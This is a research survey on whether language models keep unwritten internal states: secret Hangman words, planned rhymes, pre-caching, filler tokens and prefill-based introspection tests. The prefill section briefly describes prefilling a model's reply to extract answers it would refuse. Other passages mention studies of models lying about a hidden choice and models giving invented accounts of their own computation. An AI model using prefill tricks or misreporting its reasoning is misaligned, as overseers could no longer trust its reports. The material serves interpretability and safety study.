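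The result was less clear in a second task, where the model played a patient with a hidden illness and the program asked about symptoms. GPT-OSS 120B passed 26% of these games with only the public text. With Mem0, a memory system that extracts facts from the dialogue, it passed 50%, almost as many as the 54% it passed with its reasoning kept. A model without private memory should not pass half the games if it cannot settle on a secret. GPT-OSS 120B probably passed them because it tends to arrive at the same illness whenever it is given the same history. It strongly preferred sarcoidosis, an inflammatory disease. In Hangman, it revealed "planet" more than any other word, and GPT-OSS 20B favoured "python".

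A favourite like this is a weak version of a word fixed by the history. It can make a model's answers consistent by accident, but only until the model gives an answer that rules the favourite out. If a host tends towards "planet" but has already said that the word doesn't contain an "a", it has to find another word.

### Reasoning deleted between turns

In the public-text condition, the models could write down a word in their reasoning before the first reply, but the researchers then deleted that reasoning. Baldelli and colleagues write that standard chat interfaces also discard reasoning between turns, citing 2025 documentation from OpenAI and Hugging Face. This depends on the software around the model, so it can differ between products and change over time.

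The deletion removes the reasoning tokens and the keys and values at their positions. The keys and values for the row of underscores in the visible reply could also have carried the word forward, because the model computed them while it could attend to the reasoning. But once the reasoning is gone, the underscores follow a different text, so the software normally recomputes their keys and values without the reasoning. The only remaining trace of the word is then its effect on the visible tokens, such as the number of underscores.

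The researchers saw an example when they tried Google's Gemini 3 in November 2025. The app displays summaries of the model's reasoning, and in the first turn the secret word in the summary was "GALAXY". When the user asked whether the word contained an "A", the word in the next summary was "JUNGLE", and the model replied that there was no "A". Both words have six letters, and the visible text had preserved only the word's length.

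ChatGPT, running GPT-5.1, and Claude, running Sonnet 4.5, also answered as if they had stored a word. When the researchers challenged them, all three systems replied that they had no stored word. These replies are weak evidence about what was in the cache, because the researchers had asked each system to admit it if it could not see the word in the conversation, and a model could produce the same answer from general knowledge about language models.

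A model that has just written a word in its reasoning has no need to choose another silently, and the deletion then removes the written one. The low Hangman scores therefore measure how well a model plays after losing a written word, and they leave open whether it can choose a word without writing it. The high scores leave this open too, because the model rereads the word as tokens in its reasoning or a private note. The user never sees those tokens, but they are still the model's own output, so the model gets the word through the token route.

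### Thinking of a number

Huang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *On the Failure of Latent State Persistence in Large Language Models*, came closer to testing an unwritten choice, because 12 of their 17 models answered without written reasoning. They told each model to think of a whole number from 1 to 10 and supplied its reply themselves, a sentence confirming that it had thought of one. Then they asked whether the number was 1, or 2, and so on, with 200 separate runs for each. If a model has fixed on one number and answers honestly, its probabilities of saying yes must add up to one:

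$$\sum_{i=1}^{10}P(\text{yes}\mid \text{“Is it } i\text{?”})=1$$

For seven of the models the sum was 0, because they never said yes to any number. Four more were within 0.05 of zero.

A sum of one would not prove that a model had chosen a number, since a model that answered yes to each of the ten numbers 10% of the time would produce the same sum. The recomputation argument gives a stricter test. The text before the question was the same in every run, so any number held in the cache would also be the same. The model should therefore answer yes to one number almost every time and no to the other nine.

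One version of GPT-4o came close to this. With the sampler set to strongly favour the most likely token, it said yes to 7 in 89.5% of runs, to 6 in 8.5% and to 8 in 0.5%, and never to any other number. Huang and colleagues attribute the preference for 7 to a bias that people also show. A number fixed by the history would produce the same pattern, so this result alone doesn't distinguish the two explanations. Results for other ranges count against a fixed number. The same model's probabilities added up to 2.18 when the range was 1 to 3, so it accepted more than two of the three numbers on average, and to only 0.08 when the range was 1 to 20.

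Another of their experiments shows that contradictions are weak evidence about whether a model has chosen an object. The researchers told GPT-4o to select an object privately, then asked up to 250 questions comparing it with others, such as whether it was heavier than an elephant. The model contradicted itself in 86.5% of games. In another version, they named an object for the model at every step and gave it correct rankings of the objects by weight, length and other properties. It still contradicted itself in 72.5% of games, so even a model that had chosen an object would apparently have failed most of the time.

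### Asking what the model chose

An alternative is to ask the model for its choice repeatedly. In *Probing the Lack of Stable Internal Beliefs in LLMs* (2026), Luo, Xu and colleagues did this after each turn of a guessing game, using a copy of the conversation so that the question would not affect the rest of the game. GPT-4o's number changed in 43% of turns, and at least once in every game, even though the sampler always took the most likely token. The researchers treat these answers as a record of the model's internal belief and conclude that the belief drifts.

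Shkolnikov (2026), in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, objects that each question adds tokens and so changes the model's state before it answers. The model may first choose the number at that point. He gave two open-weight models, Gemma 4 26B and Qwen 3.6 27B, a list of ten options and told them to choose one secretly, followed by a fixed reply of "DONE". Their later answers were spread over the ten options and changed from turn to turn, much as in the earlier study. When he instead stated the secret choice in the prompt, the models gave that option about 99.9% of the probability, and their answers almost stopped changing between turns.

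Shkolnikov concludes that no choice specific to one run existed in the first condition, because every run had the same transcript. The transcript itself could still have fixed a choice, which would be the same in every run. The spread of the answers is evidence against that for these models and prompts.

When Luo and colleagues trained Qwen-2.5-14B-Instruct to keep its later answers close to its first one, the share of turns in which its answer changed fell from 37% to 14%. About 95% of games still had at least one change, so the training made the model's preference steadier but did not fix it on one number.

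Whether a model has actually made a choice also matters for research on deception. *Lying to Win* (2026) splits games of twenty questions into parallel branches to compare a model's hidden choice with its answers. If the model denies every remaining candidate, at least one denial is inconsistent with the game, but the model has lied about its choice only if it made one.

Luo and colleagues call their question a probe, but in interpretability research a probe is usually a small classifier trained to read information from activations. No published study seems to have used such a classifier to look for an unwritten Hangman word or secret number. An experimenter would have to train the classifier to predict, from the states cached at the model's first reply, which word the model would later reveal. They would also have to vary the wording of the opening, because an identical opening would produce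 the same states every time.

If the classifier succeeded, that would show that the cache contains information about the later word, but not that the model had already chosen it. The classifier might only detect differences in wording that lead the model to one word or another when someone asks. To test for a choice, the experimenter could copy the cached states of the first reply from a game that ends in "planet" into one that ends in "puzzle", leaving the second game's text unchanged. If the copied states held a choice, the model should now answer that its word contains an "a".

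## Plans and partial results that are never written

A model can prepare a word several tokens before writing it, although models mostly fail to keep a secret word through a game of Hangman. Rhyme is a clear example. The second line of a couplet has to make sense and end on the right sound. A model could look for a rhyme only when it reaches the last word, or it could find candidates first and write towards one of them. Writing towards a candidate requires information about a word that appears nowhere in the text to pass from an early position to later ones.

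### A rhyme word at the line break

In 2025, researchers at Anthropic studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku completes a couplet that begins "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". Its most probable second line was "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". To trace the computation, they built a second network that imitates the model using *features*, units that each tend to respond to one recognisable thing, such as a word or a sound. They then worked backwards from "rabbit" through this second network.

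Features at the word "it" activated features for its rhyming sound. These activated features at the line break for candidate words, including "rabbit" and "habit", before the model had written any of the second line. These candidate-word features raised the probability of "rabbit" at the position where the model chose the last word.

The imitation may differ from the model, so this was only a hypothesis. The researchers tested it by altering the activations of Claude 3.5 Haiku itself. They suppressed "rabbit" and "habit", added "green", and measured how the probability of the last word changed. They repeated this at each position, and the intervention affected the probability only at the line break.

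The planned word also shaped the words leading up to it. "Like" sets up a comparison with a rabbit, and when the researchers suppressed "rabbit", the model chose a transition that suited "habit" instead. In 25 randomly chosen poems, they also injected "rabbit" or "green" at the line break and had the model write a whole new second line. The line ended with the injected word in 70% of cases. In one poem, injecting "green" changed the second line from "Illuminating the peaceful night" to "Upon the meadow's verdant green".

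The line-break token is the same whichever rhyme the model has prepared, so later positions can get the candidate rhymes only from the keys and values cached there. Attention can read these at "was" to favour "like" as the next word, and again at "starving" to favour "rabbit".

The test on the last word changed only the state at the line break and kept the rest of the line as it was. Its result is therefore a controlled direct effect, with a later word as the outcome instead of a report, and the influence must have passed through the cached activations. The 70% figure combines this influence with that of the sampled tokens. Once the model has written "Upon the meadow's verdant", those words would suggest "green" to any reader, whatever is in the cache.

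The researchers found features for planned words in only about half the poems they examined. Either the model sometimes improvises or the imitation missed some plans. In *What's the plan?*, Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) call the study qualitative and propose much simpler tests for planning, using rhyme and question answering as cases. As with any unaltered cache, rerunning the model on the first line would reproduce the same plan.

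### Pre-caching and breadcrumbs

*Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?* (Wu, Morris and Levine, 2024) distinguishes two explanations for why a model trained to predict the next token might compute information that is useful for later ones. In *pre-caching*, the model computes something now that helps only with later tokens. In *breadcrumbs*, it computes what helps with the next token, and the result happens to help with later ones too. Recognising that a text is in French would be a breadcrumb, since it helps predict both the next word and the words after it.

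Training can produce pre-caching because it adjusts the weights to reduce the prediction errors at all positions together. Let $\ell_j$ be the error at position $j$ and $\theta_i$ the weights as used at position $i$. The weights are the same everywhere, but the separate labels show where each adjustment comes from:

$$\nabla_\theta\,\ell=\sum_i\sum_{j\ge i}\nabla_{\theta_i}\,\ell_j$$

The terms with $j=i$ change the computation at position $i$ to improve the prediction made there, while the terms with $j>i$ change it to improve later predictions, and so reward pre-caching. *Myopic training* omits the $j>i$ terms. A myopic model can still attend to earlier positions, but its training did not reward computation at those positions for helping later predictions. The difference in performance between an ordinary model and a myopic one, the *myopia gap*, therefore measures how much pre-caching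 contributes.

Wu and colleagues first tried this on a task that a small model can hardly solve without pre-caching. At each position the model receives a random number $x_n$ and a switch $z_n$, which is 1 with probability $p$ and otherwise 0. The correct answer is

$$y_n=z_n\sum_{i=1}^{10}\sin(10\,x_{n-i})+(1-z_n)\,x_n$$

The model has to repeat the current number when the switch is off, and add up the sines of the previous ten numbers when it is on. The current answer never includes the sine of the current number, but a two-layer model can compute that sine in its first layer as soon as the number arrives. When the switch comes on, its second layer can then add up ten finished sines. If it doesn't compute the sines in advance, it has to compute all ten at once in a single layer.

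The ordinary models learned to compute the sine of the current number by the end of the first layer. Wu and colleagues fitted linear functions to the models' states after that layer and could recover the sine. The functions could not have computed it from the raw number, because the two have almost no linear relationship. In terms of usable information, the first layer made the sine extractable by a linear function.

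| Probability that the switch is on | Chance that a given sine is never needed | Error, ordinary training | Error, myopic training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 90% | 0.096 | 1.10 |
| 0.1 | 35% | 0.016 | 0.97 |
| 0.3 | 3% | 0.003 | 1.03 |
| 1 | 0% | 0.007 | 1.26 |

A model that always answers zero has an error of 1.26, so the myopic models learned little or nothing about the sums. In the first row, nine out of ten sines are never needed, but the ordinary model computes them in case a later position needs them.

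### Ordinary language and larger models

The gap was much smaller in ordinary text. Wu and colleagues trained models with the 124-million-parameter GPT-2 architecture on 64-token passages. The average prediction error was 3.28 with ordinary training, 3.40 with myopic training, and 5.33 for a third model that could not read earlier positions at all. The myopic model thus kept about 94% of the benefit of reading earlier positions, which favours breadcrumbs. But much of that benefit may come from knowing what the earlier words were. Attention can read their embeddings in both the ordinary and the myopic model, so the 94% doesn't measure how useful the results computed at earlier positions are.

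Wu and colleagues gave further training, either ordinary or myopic, to models from the open Pythia family with 14 million to 2.8 billion parameters. From 70 million parameters upwards, the gap in prediction error between the two kinds of training widened as the models got larger. The researchers conclude that pre-caching matters little in small language models but is no longer negligible at 2.8 billion parameters. All of these models had already been pretrained in the ordinary way, so the myopic versions may have kept some habits that myopic training is meant to prevent.

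The gap also depends on factors other than model size. In *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*, Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026) trained tiny models on simple children's stories and found a large gap, with myopic models reaching an error of 3.29 and ordinary ones 2.53. Parts of speech and grammatical relations were about equally easy to read from the states of both kinds of model. In the ordinary models, pre-caching did contribute to a feature for how far into the story a token came, which depends on more than grammar.

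Rofin and colleagues add a third explanation, *circuit sharing*. A transformer applies the same weights at every position, so a computation learned for one position also runs at others, whether or not it is useful there. A model that had learned to find rhymes at the end of a line might start finding them at the line break simply because the same weights apply there.

For a larger model, Gemma 2 with 2 billion parameters, they could not repeat the training, so they removed one feature at a time from the finished model. If $d_j$ is how much removing a feature at position $i$ changes the model's prediction of token $j$, the ratio

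$$Q=\frac{\sum_{j>i+1}d_j}{d_{i+1}}$$

is high for features that matter mainly for later tokens. Separately, they trained linear functions to predict tokens up to five places further ahead from the state at a single position. If the model's ability to look ahead came from pre-caching, these functions should rely on features with a high $Q$. They relied on them less than on the others. Rofin and colleagues take this as strong evidence for breadcrumbs and against implicit planning as the source of look-ahead.

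This result from Gemma is compatible with the rhyme experiments. Topic and grammar make many words in ordinary text predictable, so a state can predict a later word without containing a plan to write it. The result is a good reason not to infer planning from prediction alone. The rhyme experiments provide a different kind of evidence, because changing the state changed the later words. They also used text in which one particular later word matters unusually much.

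How far ahead a model prepares also seems to depend on what it is writing. In *Internal Planning in Language Models*, Ustaomeroglu, Askin and colleagues (2025) trained small models on an artificial grammar and on finding paths through a network of numbered points. They compressed the states computed over the prompt, and the state that selects each later token, into short codes and measured how much information the codes shared. The shared information fell to about a fifth of its starting value within ten tokens for the grammar, but stayed high for paths. On short paths, the prompt states shared more information with the choice of the second intermediate point than with the choice of the first, as might happen if the model worked backwards from the goal.

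In the path task, every network had two correct routes and one incorrect route, the decoy. When a model trained in the usual way found a correct route, its prompt states contained 7.6 times as much information about the other correct route as about the decoy. For longer paths, the ratio was only 1.45. The model had apparently worked out something about an answer it never gave. But Ustaomeroglu and colleagues did not alter any states. The prompt determines both the early states and the later ones, so the two could share information even if the later positions worked out the path again from the prompt.

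Pre-caching and breadcrumbs are different explanations for why a useful state exists. Later positions read the state through the cache under both, but the explanation matters for self-reports because it affects what information the cache is likely to hold. Someone who asks a model what it was doing at an earlier position mostly wants to know what it was using to choose the next word, and breadcrumbs are traces of that. A record kept specifically for later questions about the model would be pre-caching, and training would produce one only if it rewarded answers that drew on such a record.

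### Meaningless tokens before an answer

*Filler tokens*, such as a row of dots, contain no information about the problem and, unlike a line break, have no function in the text. A model may still answer better when they come before its answer. *Let's Think Dot by Dot* (Pfau, Merrill and Bowman, 2024) described this kind of hidden computation.

To test whether pre-caching explains it, Wu and colleagues trained GPT-2-sized models on multiplication. The models saw each number with its last digit first and zeros added at the end, so 73 would become "3 7 0 0" when filling four places. Numbers of up to five digits filled five places in one version of the task and ten in the other, where the last five places were always zeros and gave no information about the number.

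The extra zeros made the model multiply more accurately after ordinary training but substantially less accurately after myopic training. Wu and colleagues explain that predicting another zero is trivial, so ordinary training can teach the model to use the computation at those positions for the multiplication. Myopic training does not reward this, and the longer input makes it harder for attention to find the relevant digits.

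Any multiplication done at the extra zeros can reach the answer only through cached states. The zeros are the same for every problem, so the tokens themselves carry no information about the product, but the keys and values at their positions differ between problems because attention has brought in the digits. The myopic model had the same spacing between the numbers and did worse, which is evidence against the longer input helping for some other reason, such as that spacing. Blocking attention to the extra zeros in the trained model would be a more direct test.

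Filler gives a model more positions but no more layers. Under the depth rule, GPT-2's 12 layers can carry out at most 12 dependent steps in a row, however many zeros there are. The extra positions let the model compute several partial products in parallel. Writing out intermediate results avoids the depth limit, so filler can replace written reasoning only where much of the work can be done in parallel.

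These were small models trained on a single task, with the padding present throughout training. They show that a transformer can learn to use filler, which doesn't imply that a chat model will benefit from dots added to its prompt. If a model does benefit, nobody can reconstruct the computation from the filler tokens, and the model would have to use cached activations to report any results stored at those positions.

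### Which unwritten contents a model can put into words

A model can use a partial result without being able to report it. The Anthropic researchers who studied rhyme also asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for 36 + 59. The model estimated on one path that the sum was near 92, worked out on another that the last digit was 5, and combined the two into 95. When they asked how it had got the answer, it said it had added the ones, carried the 1 and added the tens. The researchers note that a model learns to explain calculations by imitating explanations in its training text, which is different from how it learns to calculate.

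Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, tried to find out which internal contents a model can put into words. They worked mainly with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Their tool, the *Jacobian lens*, starts from how a small change to the stream at one position and layer affects the final-layer state at that position and every later one, averaged over many positions and a thousand prompts:

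$$J_\ell=E_{\,t,\;t'\ge t}\left[\frac{\partial h_{t'}^{L}}{\partial h_{t}^{\ell}}\right]$$

Multiplying by the output matrix then gives, for each vocabulary entry, a direction that on average makes the model more likely to output that entry now or later. The calculation holds the text fixed, so any effect on a later position comes through attention. Combinations of a few such directions form a set of states that Gurnee and colleagues call the *J-space*. It accounts for at most a tenth of the variation in the model's activations.

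They told the model to think of something, such as a sport, and name it, then replaced its internal representation of the sport it was about to name with that of another. Replacing only the part inside the J-space put the new word among the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials. Replacing the rest, about 93% of the representation, did so in only 5%. This difference follows partly from the definition of the J-space, whose directions they chose for their effect on what the model says.

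Their experiments on reasoning are less open to that objection. To complete "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", a model has to identify the animal as a spider without writing the word. When Gurnee and colleagues swapped the "spider" direction for the "ant" direction, the answer changed from 8 to 6. Across 90 such two-step questions, swapping the J-space part of the unwritten step's representation changed the answer accordingly in 61% of cases, while swapping the rest of the representation did so in 28%. When they also prevented the rest from affecting the J-space in later layers, the 28% fell to 6%.

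The planned rhyme also appears in the J-space. After the line "The soldier marched into the night", the lens showed "fight" at the start of the second line, and the model wrote "Prepared to face the coming fight". When Gurnee and colleagues replaced "fight" with "light" in the J-space, the line ended in "morning light". They generally made such replacements at every position, so this test is weaker evidence about the cached route than the earlier one, which altered only the line break. The result suggests that the model holds the planned word in a form it could say if asked, but the researchers measured only which line it wrote and did not ask what it had planned.

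Other information guides the model without entering the J-space. When Claude continues a text with lines of even length, it has to track the length of the current line. The lens showed no numbers during this task, and swapping the directions for numbers in the forties with those for numbers in the sixties didn't move the line break. When Gurnee and colleagues asked the model for the length of a line, numbers appeared in the lens and the model answered 46. The same swap changed the answer to 65.

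Even when something is in the J-space, the model may be using a different copy of it. When the model was given a Spanish passage, the word "Spanish" appeared in the lens whether the model had to name the language or just continue the text. Replacing it with "French" changed the model's answer about the language and changed its example of a famous author in that language from García Márquez to Victor Hugo, but the model still continued the passage in fluent Spanish. Its report and its writing used different representations of the same fact, so in an altered model the report could be wrong about what the writing relied on.

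Suppressing the J-space altogether also affected some tasks much more than others. The model answered multiple-choice questions and extracted facts from a passage almost as well as before, but its accuracy on two-step questions fell to near zero under the strongest suppression. In a summary of the work, Anthropic describes these results broadly as the loss of the model's "higher-order cognitive functions". On school mathematics problems, suppression did much less damage when the model wrote out its steps than when it answered directly. Apparently, the model could then read some intermediate results from the written tokens instead of relying on cached activations.

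The contents of the J-space at earlier positions can also affect a later report. Gurnee and colleagues told the model that someone might have implanted a thought in its activations, and added the direction for a word such as "lightning" only while the model processed the user's turn. In most trials, the model named the word when it later reported what it had detected.

A question placed before a text can influence what the model puts into the J-space while reading. Gurnee and colleagues put one of two questions before the same passage, asking either for the next word or for its part of speech. When asked for the next word, the model predicted an adjective, but "adjective" appeared in the lens only when the question was about the part of speech. If someone asks a model how it wrote a couplet, the question comes after the keys and values at the line break are already fixed. These may hold a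 planned rhyme in a form that the model can name. If the model used a line length only to place a break, the length probably isn't stored in such a form, and the positions after the question would have to convert it into a number or count the characters again.

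## A prefilled word that the model disowns or accepts

A question about a single word is easier to study than a question about how a model wrote a whole couplet. When a user asks whether the model meant to say a particular word in its last reply, the question is about a specific earlier state, the prediction the model made just before that word. If that prediction gave the word a very low probability, "it was an accident" is a reasonable answer.

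A researcher can ask a model about a word it would not have chosen by using a *prefill*, text that someone else writes into the model's turn so that it appears as the model's own output. Some users prefill a reply with words of agreement to get an answer that the model would otherwise refuse to give. Developers train models to resist such tricks, and *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* describes Claude as reasonably good at noticing output that is out of character.

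### The test and its controls

Lindsey asked Claude models to read a sentence, such as "The painting hung crookedly on the wall", and immediately name the word it made them think of. He then filled in the answer himself with a random word, such as "bread". In the next turn he asked, "Did you mean to say that, or was it an accident?" The models usually disowned the word.

He then repeated the test with concept injection. To get a vector for "bread", he recorded the model's activations just before it replied to "Tell me about bread" and subtracted the average for 100 other words. He added this vector to the residual stream in one layer, only at the positions of the sentence and not at the prefilled word or the question. With the vector added, the model more often answered that the word was its own. Because the vector was recorded when the model was about to talk about bread, it may resemble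 an intention to say the word.

In the two successful examples that Lindsey prints, Claude Opus 4.1 also made up a reason why the word had come to mind. One reason was plausible, and the model stood by it. In the "bread" example, the model found its own explanation bizarre and backed away from the claim. Neither explanation mentioned the injection, which was the real cause, so a verdict can depend on an earlier state even when the model invents the reason for it.

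Lindsey's systematic test used 50 random sentence-word pairs, five injection strengths from 1 to 16, and layers spread evenly through the model. Claude Sonnet 4 read up to 20 tokens of each reply and judged whether the model claimed to have meant the word. The *apology rate* is the share of replies in which the model made no such claim. A reply that claimed the word and then took it back still counted as a claim. Lindsey plots the rates as curves but doesn't give the numbers in the text.

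*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* compares three conditions: no injection, injection of the prefilled word's concept, and injection of a random other concept. The random concept controls for effects that any injection would produce. For example, *Introspection or entropy?*, an online post about open models, reports that injection made "yes" more likely even for unrelated questions, such as whether the Earth is flat. A general bias toward "yes" could turn "it was an accident" into "yes, I meant it", but a random concept should produce about as much of this bias as the matching one. In Opus 4.1, injecting the matching concept significantly lowered the apology rate within a certain range of layers.

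In another control, Lindsey injected the matching concept after the prefill, at the positions of the question. This had no similar effect, so it isn't enough for "bread" to be active while the model considers its answer. He also checked whether the model could still copy the sentence, in case the injection had overwritten its reading of the text. In a related experiment with the same setup, Opus 4.1 could both repeat the sentence word for word and name the injected concept at intermediate injection strengths.

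The apology rate fell most in Opus 4.1 and Opus 4, but it also fell in many of the other Claude models. Lindsey took each model's largest drop over all layers and strengths, which tends to exaggerate the effect. If the true apology rate were 80%, a rate measured on 50 trials would have a standard error of about 6 percentage points, and the lowest of 40 such measurements would typically be more than 10 points too low. Lindsey measured each drop from the lower of the two baselines, which offsets some of this. Small drops in the weaker models could still be noise, while a drop across a range of layers in Opus 4.1 is harder to attribute to luck. A model that seldom apologises also has a rate that can't fall as far.

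The sentence, the prefilled word and the question are the same in every condition, so the change in the apology rate is a controlled direct effect, apart from any influence of the first few words of the reply on the rest. This is good evidence that some Claude models use the cached route when they judge whether they meant a word. It doesn't show that they can tell who wrote the word, because a model that had sampled "bread" by an unlikely draw would have the same cached states and disown it just as readily.

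### Recomputing the answer or consulting the prediction

Lindsey considers two ways a model could reach its verdict. It could work out again, from the sentence alone, what it would have said, or it could consult the prediction it made before the prefilled word appeared, which he calls its earlier "intention". He treats these as the ends of a spectrum, because the model can also attend to states between the raw words and the finished prediction. He concludes that Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 seem to refer to their earlier predictions.

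The injection does not separate the two explanations. Let $A$ be the cached states at the sentence's positions. Let $P$ be the cached states at the *answer slot*, meaning the positions between the sentence and the prefilled word, where the model predicts its answer. The verdict $R$ may draw on both:

```
  sentence A  ------>  answer slot P  ------>  verdict R
       |                                          ^
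       |                                          |
       +------------------------------------------+
```

With $w$ for the prefilled word, this gives

$$P=p(A),\qquad R=r(A,\,P,\,w)$$

When Lindsey changes $A$ to $A'$, the prediction changes too, because the answer slot attends to the sentence. His experiment therefore compares $r(A',\,p(A'),\,w)$ with $r(A,\,p(A),\,w)$. The injection changes the evidence for both methods, since a model that uses its prediction gets "bread" from $p(A')$, and one that ignores the prediction has to attend to the sentence again and gets "bread" from the altered states $A'$.

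The injection result does count against one extreme version of recomputation, in which the model reconstructs its answer from the keys and values in the lower layers alone. An injection in the middle of the network leaves those unchanged, so it would not affect the reconstructed answer. But the model normally uses its upper layers to answer a question about a sentence, and would presumably use them again when recomputing the answer.

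The controls rule out other explanations, but they don't settle whether the model recomputes its answer or consults its earlier prediction. Injecting the concept into the question leaves the sentence's states intact, so a model that recomputed its answer from the sentence would still disown "bread". The model's ability to copy the sentence doesn't help much either, because Lindsey suggests that copying may use attention in early layers, while reports of an injected concept use later ones. A model could then repeat the line about the painting correctly and still recompute its answer from upper-layer states in which bread is prominent. Injecting a random concept such as "trumpets" doesn't help because it doesn't match the prefilled word in either case.

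The best layer was slightly past the middle. A layer about two thirds of the way up had no effect here, although it worked best for getting the model to name an injected concept when it answered the same prompt freely. Lindsey takes this difference as a sign of separate mechanisms. Under the depth rule, another possible reason is that an injection two thirds of the way up leaves enough layers for naming the concept but not for judging a prefilled word. To name the concept, the model only has to bring it from the sentence to the answer slot, which takes one step. To judge a prefilled word by an earlier prediction, the model also has to bring that prediction to a position after the question and compare it with the word. Recomputing the answer and then comparing it would also take extra steps.

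If so, a late injection could make the model likely to say "bread" on its own, yet also make it deny having meant the word when someone else supplies it. The denial would then be wrong about the model's earlier prediction, because too few layers remained after the injection to use it.

### Concordance heads

Lindsey suggests that *concordance heads*, attention heads that check whether two things fit together, might do the comparing. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, found them in Claude 3.5 Haiku by asking it whether a banana is yellow. At the position of the colour, some heads attended strongly to "banana" when the colour was yellow, and others, the *discordance heads*, did so when it was red. The first group contributed to the answer "Yes" and the second to "No". The same heads seemed to distinguish "18+5=23" from "18+6=23".

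The check happens in the attention score. To test this, Kamath and colleagues weakened "yellow" and added "red" on the query side of these heads. The concordance heads attended less to "banana", the discordance heads attended more, and the answer changed from "Yes" to "No". Amplifying a single head's output was enough to reverse the answer. Changing a "No" to a "Yes" through the concordance heads took a stronger intervention than changing a "Yes" to a "No" through the discordance heads. The researchers suggest that several heads may each check a different aspect of a claim, and that all of these checks must pass before the model accepts it.

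Lindsey proposes that the query represents the prefilled word and the key represents the word the model was going to say. This is a guess, since he did not trace the heads in the prefill experiment. The banana example points to a simpler possibility, because the heads there compared "yellow" with "banana" directly. Kamath and colleagues had expected the model to work out the banana's colour first and then compare it with the stated colour, but they found no clear evidence of this. They also found no clear evidence of a separately computed sum in the arithmetic example.

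In the same way, a head could compare "bread" directly with the sentence about the painting, without consulting an earlier prediction or producing a new one. The injection would affect this comparison too. If the injected vector is $v$ and its strength is $\alpha$, and if we ignore normalisation, the score between a query $q$ and the key at sentence position $i$ in the next layer becomes

$$\frac{q\cdot k_i'}{\sqrt{d_k}}=\frac{q\cdot k_i}{\sqrt{d_k}}+\alpha\,\frac{q\cdot (vW_K)}{\sqrt{d_k}}$$

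In a head that matches related concepts, the last term should be positive when the query is for "bread" and the key contains the "bread" vector, and smaller when the key contains the "trumpets" vector instead. This would produce both Lindsey's main result and his random-concept control result, but "I meant to say that" would then mean only that the word fits what the model read.

*Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) raises a similar doubt about models that detect injected thoughts. These models may represent something about their own states, or they may only sense and report an irregularity. The mismatch between "bread" and a crooked painting is one such irregularity, and a model could also notice it in someone else's conversation.

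### Surprise and the explicit verdict

The position of the prefilled word itself may also contain useful evidence. When a model reads a word, it can compare it with what it expected and record how surprising it was. A later question could then draw on that record. The surprise of a word $w$ and the uncertainty of the model's prediction, called its *entropy*, are

$$S(w)=-\log p(w),\qquad H=-\sum_v p_v\log p_v$$

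When a model samples from its own probabilities, the average surprise of the sampled tokens equals the entropy. If a passage is consistently more surprising than that, the model probably didn't generate it.

In *From Simulation to Enaction*, G. and Lindsey (2026) found that chat models respond to this difference even when nobody asks about it. They had five open models answer the same 20 prompts and then read one another's answers. Each model predicted with less uncertainty when reading its own answers than when reading any other model's. The gap was almost absent in models with about 2 billion parameters and largest at about 70 billion. A version of Llama 3.1 70B without chat training did not show it.

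They also found a representation of surprise inside the chat version, Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. Pushing the model's activations towards high surprise made its next predictions more uncertain. The model's explicit verdicts on whether it meant a prefilled word did not rely on this representation, although a record of surprise would be a convenient basis for disowning the word.

To test those verdicts, G. and Lindsey used eight pairs of prompts. In one pair, the open prompt asked the model to think of a food and explain why it was interesting, and the specific prompt asked it to describe haggis. The model answered and then judged whether someone had prefilled the beginning of its answer. When the researchers started its reply to the open prompt with "Haggis is", the model reported a prefill.

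They then replaced the cached keys and values of the open prompt with those of the specific one, which had the same number of tokens. This swap could change the verdict even after the model had finished its answer. In the five topics where short prefills reliably triggered detection, the probability of the verdict "prefilled" was between 0.56 and 0.99 before the swap. Afterwards it was 0.16 for chemical elements and below 0.01 for the other four. Conversely, when the model had freely chosen a food and the researchers swapped in the keys and values of the haggis prompt, the model wrongly reported a prefill. They could produce such false reports in all eight topics, though they had to choose a suitable moment for the swap in each.

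The late swap did not change the states at the answer's own positions, so any surprise recorded there cannot explain the changed verdicts. The researchers also split the swap's effect into a part that matched their representations of surprise and entropy and a remainder. The matching part alone did not change the verdict, and the remainder reproduced the whole effect. The model seems to compare its answer with the prompt only when it is about to give a verdict.

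G. and Lindsey interpret the cached prompt states as a stored intention, since chat models mostly settle on a topic before writing their first token. But the swapped states came from a different prompt, so they changed the recorded request along with any intention. If the model only looked back at the request, a swapped-in request to describe haggis would make "Haggis is" a natural way to begin. In the reverse case, the request would be about haggis and the answer about some other food, so the two would not match. Recomputation, or a direct check of whether the prefill fits the prompt, explains both results at least as well as a stored intention does.

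This is the closest test in an open model. No one appears to have published an exact replication of Lindsey's prefill experiment, either in an open model or in a Claude model newer than the ones he used. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, ran a behavioural test of whether models notice prefills that contradict preferences they otherwise express consistently. When asked, Claude Opus 4.5, a newer model, detected between 9% and 35% of such prefills and raised no false alarms. A model could do this by working out its preference again and comparing it with the prefilled one, so the result doesn't favour either of Lindsey's explanations. But it suggests that random words make the task easy, since a preference the model doesn't share, unlike a random word, can still be a sensible thing to write.

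### Changing the sentence and the prediction separately

To separate the explanations, an experimenter would have to change the sentence's states and the prediction independently. The experimenter could run Lindsey's test with and without the injection, save both caches, and combine the sentence's entries from one run with the answer slot's entries from the other. The text is the same in both runs, so the entries' positions match. The model would then process the prefilled word and the question using the combined cache.

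| Sentence entries | Answer-slot entries | If the model returns to the sentence | If it consults its prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| normal | normal | disowns "bread" | disowns "bread" |
| injected | injected | claims "bread" | claims "bread" |
| normal | injected | disowns "bread" | claims "bread" |
| injected | normal | claims "bread" | disowns "bread" |

Lindsey's experiment covers the first two rows, where the explanations agree. The late swap in Llama resembles the last row if the replaced entries did not include the markers that open the model's turn, where it predicts its first word. In that swap, the verdict followed the prompt. But the swap also changed the recorded request, and the combined cache would leave it unchanged. If the apology rate fell somewhat in both mixed rows, the model would be using both sources.

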